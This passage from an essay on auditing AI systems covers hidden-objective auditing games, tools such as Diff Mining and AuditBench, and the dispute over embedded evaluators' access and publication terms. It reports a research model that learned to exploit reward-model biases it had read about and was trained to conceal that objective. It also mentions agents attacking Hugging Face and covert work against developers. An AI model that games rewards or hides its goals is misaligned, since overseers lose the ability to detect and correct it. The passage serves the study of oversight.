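Several forms of "AI" led the ranking for the open copy, which correctly suggested the theme of the hidden objective. "Kotlin", a programming language, came fifth and "chocolate" eighth. The researchers linked tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases. Different texts revealed different biases. Spanish text, for example, produced words for colours, matching a bias about answers in Spanish.

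This gives an auditor a good start, but it is less than finding a third of the biases, because the researchers already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know which subject to test, but not that the invented bias penalises one particular feature of Kotlin code. The team has not tested whether the tokens would help auditors win the original game. A commercial assistant's post-training also changes many habits at once, so any single bias would be less likely to appear in the ranking.

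Diff Mining requires access to the model from before training and the scores for every token from both versions, but not the training data or weights. API customers normally can't get the earlier model or the full scores, but a developer could provide both through a restricted service. This would reveal much less to the auditor than a copy of the developer's alignment data.

Anthropic's auditing agents provide better evidence on whether training data matters, because an AI agent can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. The agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* could chat with the original model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key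 to its success. The researchers caution that they had developed the agent on the same game, and that it sometimes struggled with tasks a person would not, such as keeping track of a long investigation.

A larger test seems to suggest that auditors can manage with less access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and gave an agent 13 sets of tools. The agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time using conversation alone, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools, which had a second model write many varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internals gave mixed results, partly because the agent often failed to use good evidence it already had.

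However, the agent could submit up to ten guesses per model, and some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in nearly every reply. None of the 13 sets of tools included the training data, so *AuditBench* can't show that auditors can do without it. It also found that behaviours taught through documents were much easier to detect than those taught through example conversations, so an auditor who doesn't know how a developer trained its model can't easily judge how much a failed search means.

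This matters because Marks hopes that developers will one day cite failed searches by skilled auditors as evidence that a model has no hidden goals. If d is the chance that auditors find a hidden objective when there is one, and they never raise a false alarm, a model with a 10% chance of having one before the audit has this chance after they find nothing:

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

The chance falls to 2.7% if d is 75%, but only to 8.8% if d is 13%, the success rate of Anthropic's single agent. The public could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean report by auditors with too little access.

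### Published flaws as training material

The auditing game also supports an argument for secrecy. Pretraining text from the web includes papers and posts about faults in reward models, and a model trained on descriptions of a fault might learn to exploit it.

For the open copy, Sheshadri and colleagues removed from the reward training every example in which any of five biases applied, although the model had read about all five. DPO on the remaining biases still made the model exploit these five more often. It had apparently learned to do whatever the documents claimed reward models rate highly, not only the specific things that had earned it high scores. Models that imitated high-scoring answers instead of training with DPO did not extend this behavior to the five biases.

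If the same thing happened with a commercial assistant, the Oxford studies of reward models or OpenAI's explanation of its goblins could help a later model find something to exploit. The open copy could also state its supposed knowledge. Before its concealment training, it attributed one of its habits to reward models and cited a University of Oxford study from December 2024. That study is part of the fiction and is unrelated to the real Oxford research.

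The experiment probably exaggerates the danger from ordinary publication. The documents were written to teach the biases, and the researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting most of them. A few papers among trillions of words of training text would have a weaker effect. Developers can also filter such papers out, or read them and fix the reward so that a model gains nothing by trying to exploit the old fault.

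The argument therefore supports a delay more than permanent secrecy. Someone who finds a fault in a reward model still in use could tell its developer first and publish after the repair, as security researchers often do with software. The risk also depends on what is published. A readable rubric, such as those from OpenAI's ARGO, describes in words what a reward favours, and a later model could learn directly from that description, whereas preference data and weights usually contain no written description of their faults.

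### The dispute over embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their editorial independence a few days later.

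Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter that month. It calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. On 13 October, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

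Anthropic answered that the report did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

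Neither reply rules out what the sources described. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and a company can heavily influence a report through redactions without approving the whole text. But one source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators at OpenAI may learn less from staff than their formal access allows.

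### What the agreements allow

Both companies have since reached agreements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's for Apollo, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

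| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, researchers |
| Stated limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs |
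| Company's control over reports | No veto over findings, but narrowly defined redactions | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's right to object | May question redactions in public without revealing the content | May explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

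Apollo also agreed to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because they don't provide employee-level access.

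### Whether evaluators can see the rewards

OpenAI describes the access in general terms as including source code, training and evaluation data, and model checkpoints. Preference data would count as training data, so evaluators may be able to see it when an assessment requires it. The description does not mention reward models, rubrics or other graders.

This omission matters for Apollo's task. One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. With past training episodes and their scores, Apollo could check whether OpenAI had rewarded such behaviour, but it would have to run the grader on new examples to find out how the grader would score behaviour that has not yet occurred. Goodfire would also need to run the grader, because its assignment includes monitoring and debugging training runs.

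Anthropic's stated exclusions don't mention reward models or graders either. METR's access is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, so METR can probably examine reward models and graders if those teams can. It could then carry out the random check of reward inputs that Redwood Research recommended. But the exclusion of customer data could keep METR from reading comparisons that come from real conversations with Claude.

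As of early December 2026, neither company's announced terms explicitly promise an evaluator the right to score new answers with a current reward model. Lambert asked for this kind of access in 2023, and the Oxford researchers had it for open reward models.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Giving auditors access leaves open how much the public should learn. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She thinks AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so she wants evaluators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, instead of only checking whether a company kept its promises.

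She gives three reasons for publication. Competitors can learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development than the companies' employees, can help set standards. Publication also lets others judge the evaluators, so a company can't easily hire a friendly one and present its verdict as independent.

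Applied to reward models, Cotra's argument implies that evaluators should report more than the fact that they found a bias. Other developers could use the finding only if the report included the test prompts and scoring method, so that they could run the same test on their own reward models. The report could omit the original model's weights and all user conversations.

Cotra concedes that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and must accept redactions to protect intellectual property. The Hugging Face report described its methods in an appendix but left out the team's prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret its evidence about as well as she can.

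### The case for confidential inspection

Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information, including details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It would rather give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This approach can cover material that a company has good reason not to publish, such as ratings of real conversations and graders it currently uses. It also keeps descriptions of unfixed reward flaws out of later models' training data.

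METR's first major report on Anthropic since the pledge shows the drawback of confidential access. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating the company's research, in a project separate from the embedded evaluations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

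METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose which of them relied on redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that its report did not achieve evidence transparency and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

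Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially valuable and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. This defence is reasonable for a report on how a company speeds up its research, but it would be much less convincing for a report that a reward model favours flattery or penalises the names of certain groups, because a rival can't use that information to build a more capable model.

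A company's control over access can affect the evidence evaluators see and how they word their report, as well as what they redact. Unlike a redaction, a criticism that an evaluator has softened isn't visible to readers. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters reports that the two groups changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

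Companies could use another auditing game to test whether their access terms are adequate. A company could plant a known fault in a reward model, train an assistant with that model, and give several teams only the access its contracts allow. Other teams could also get the reward model and alignment data. Because the fault would be artificial, the company could publish the full results without exposing its real rewards. The public would then learn how much confidence to place in an audit that finds nothing.
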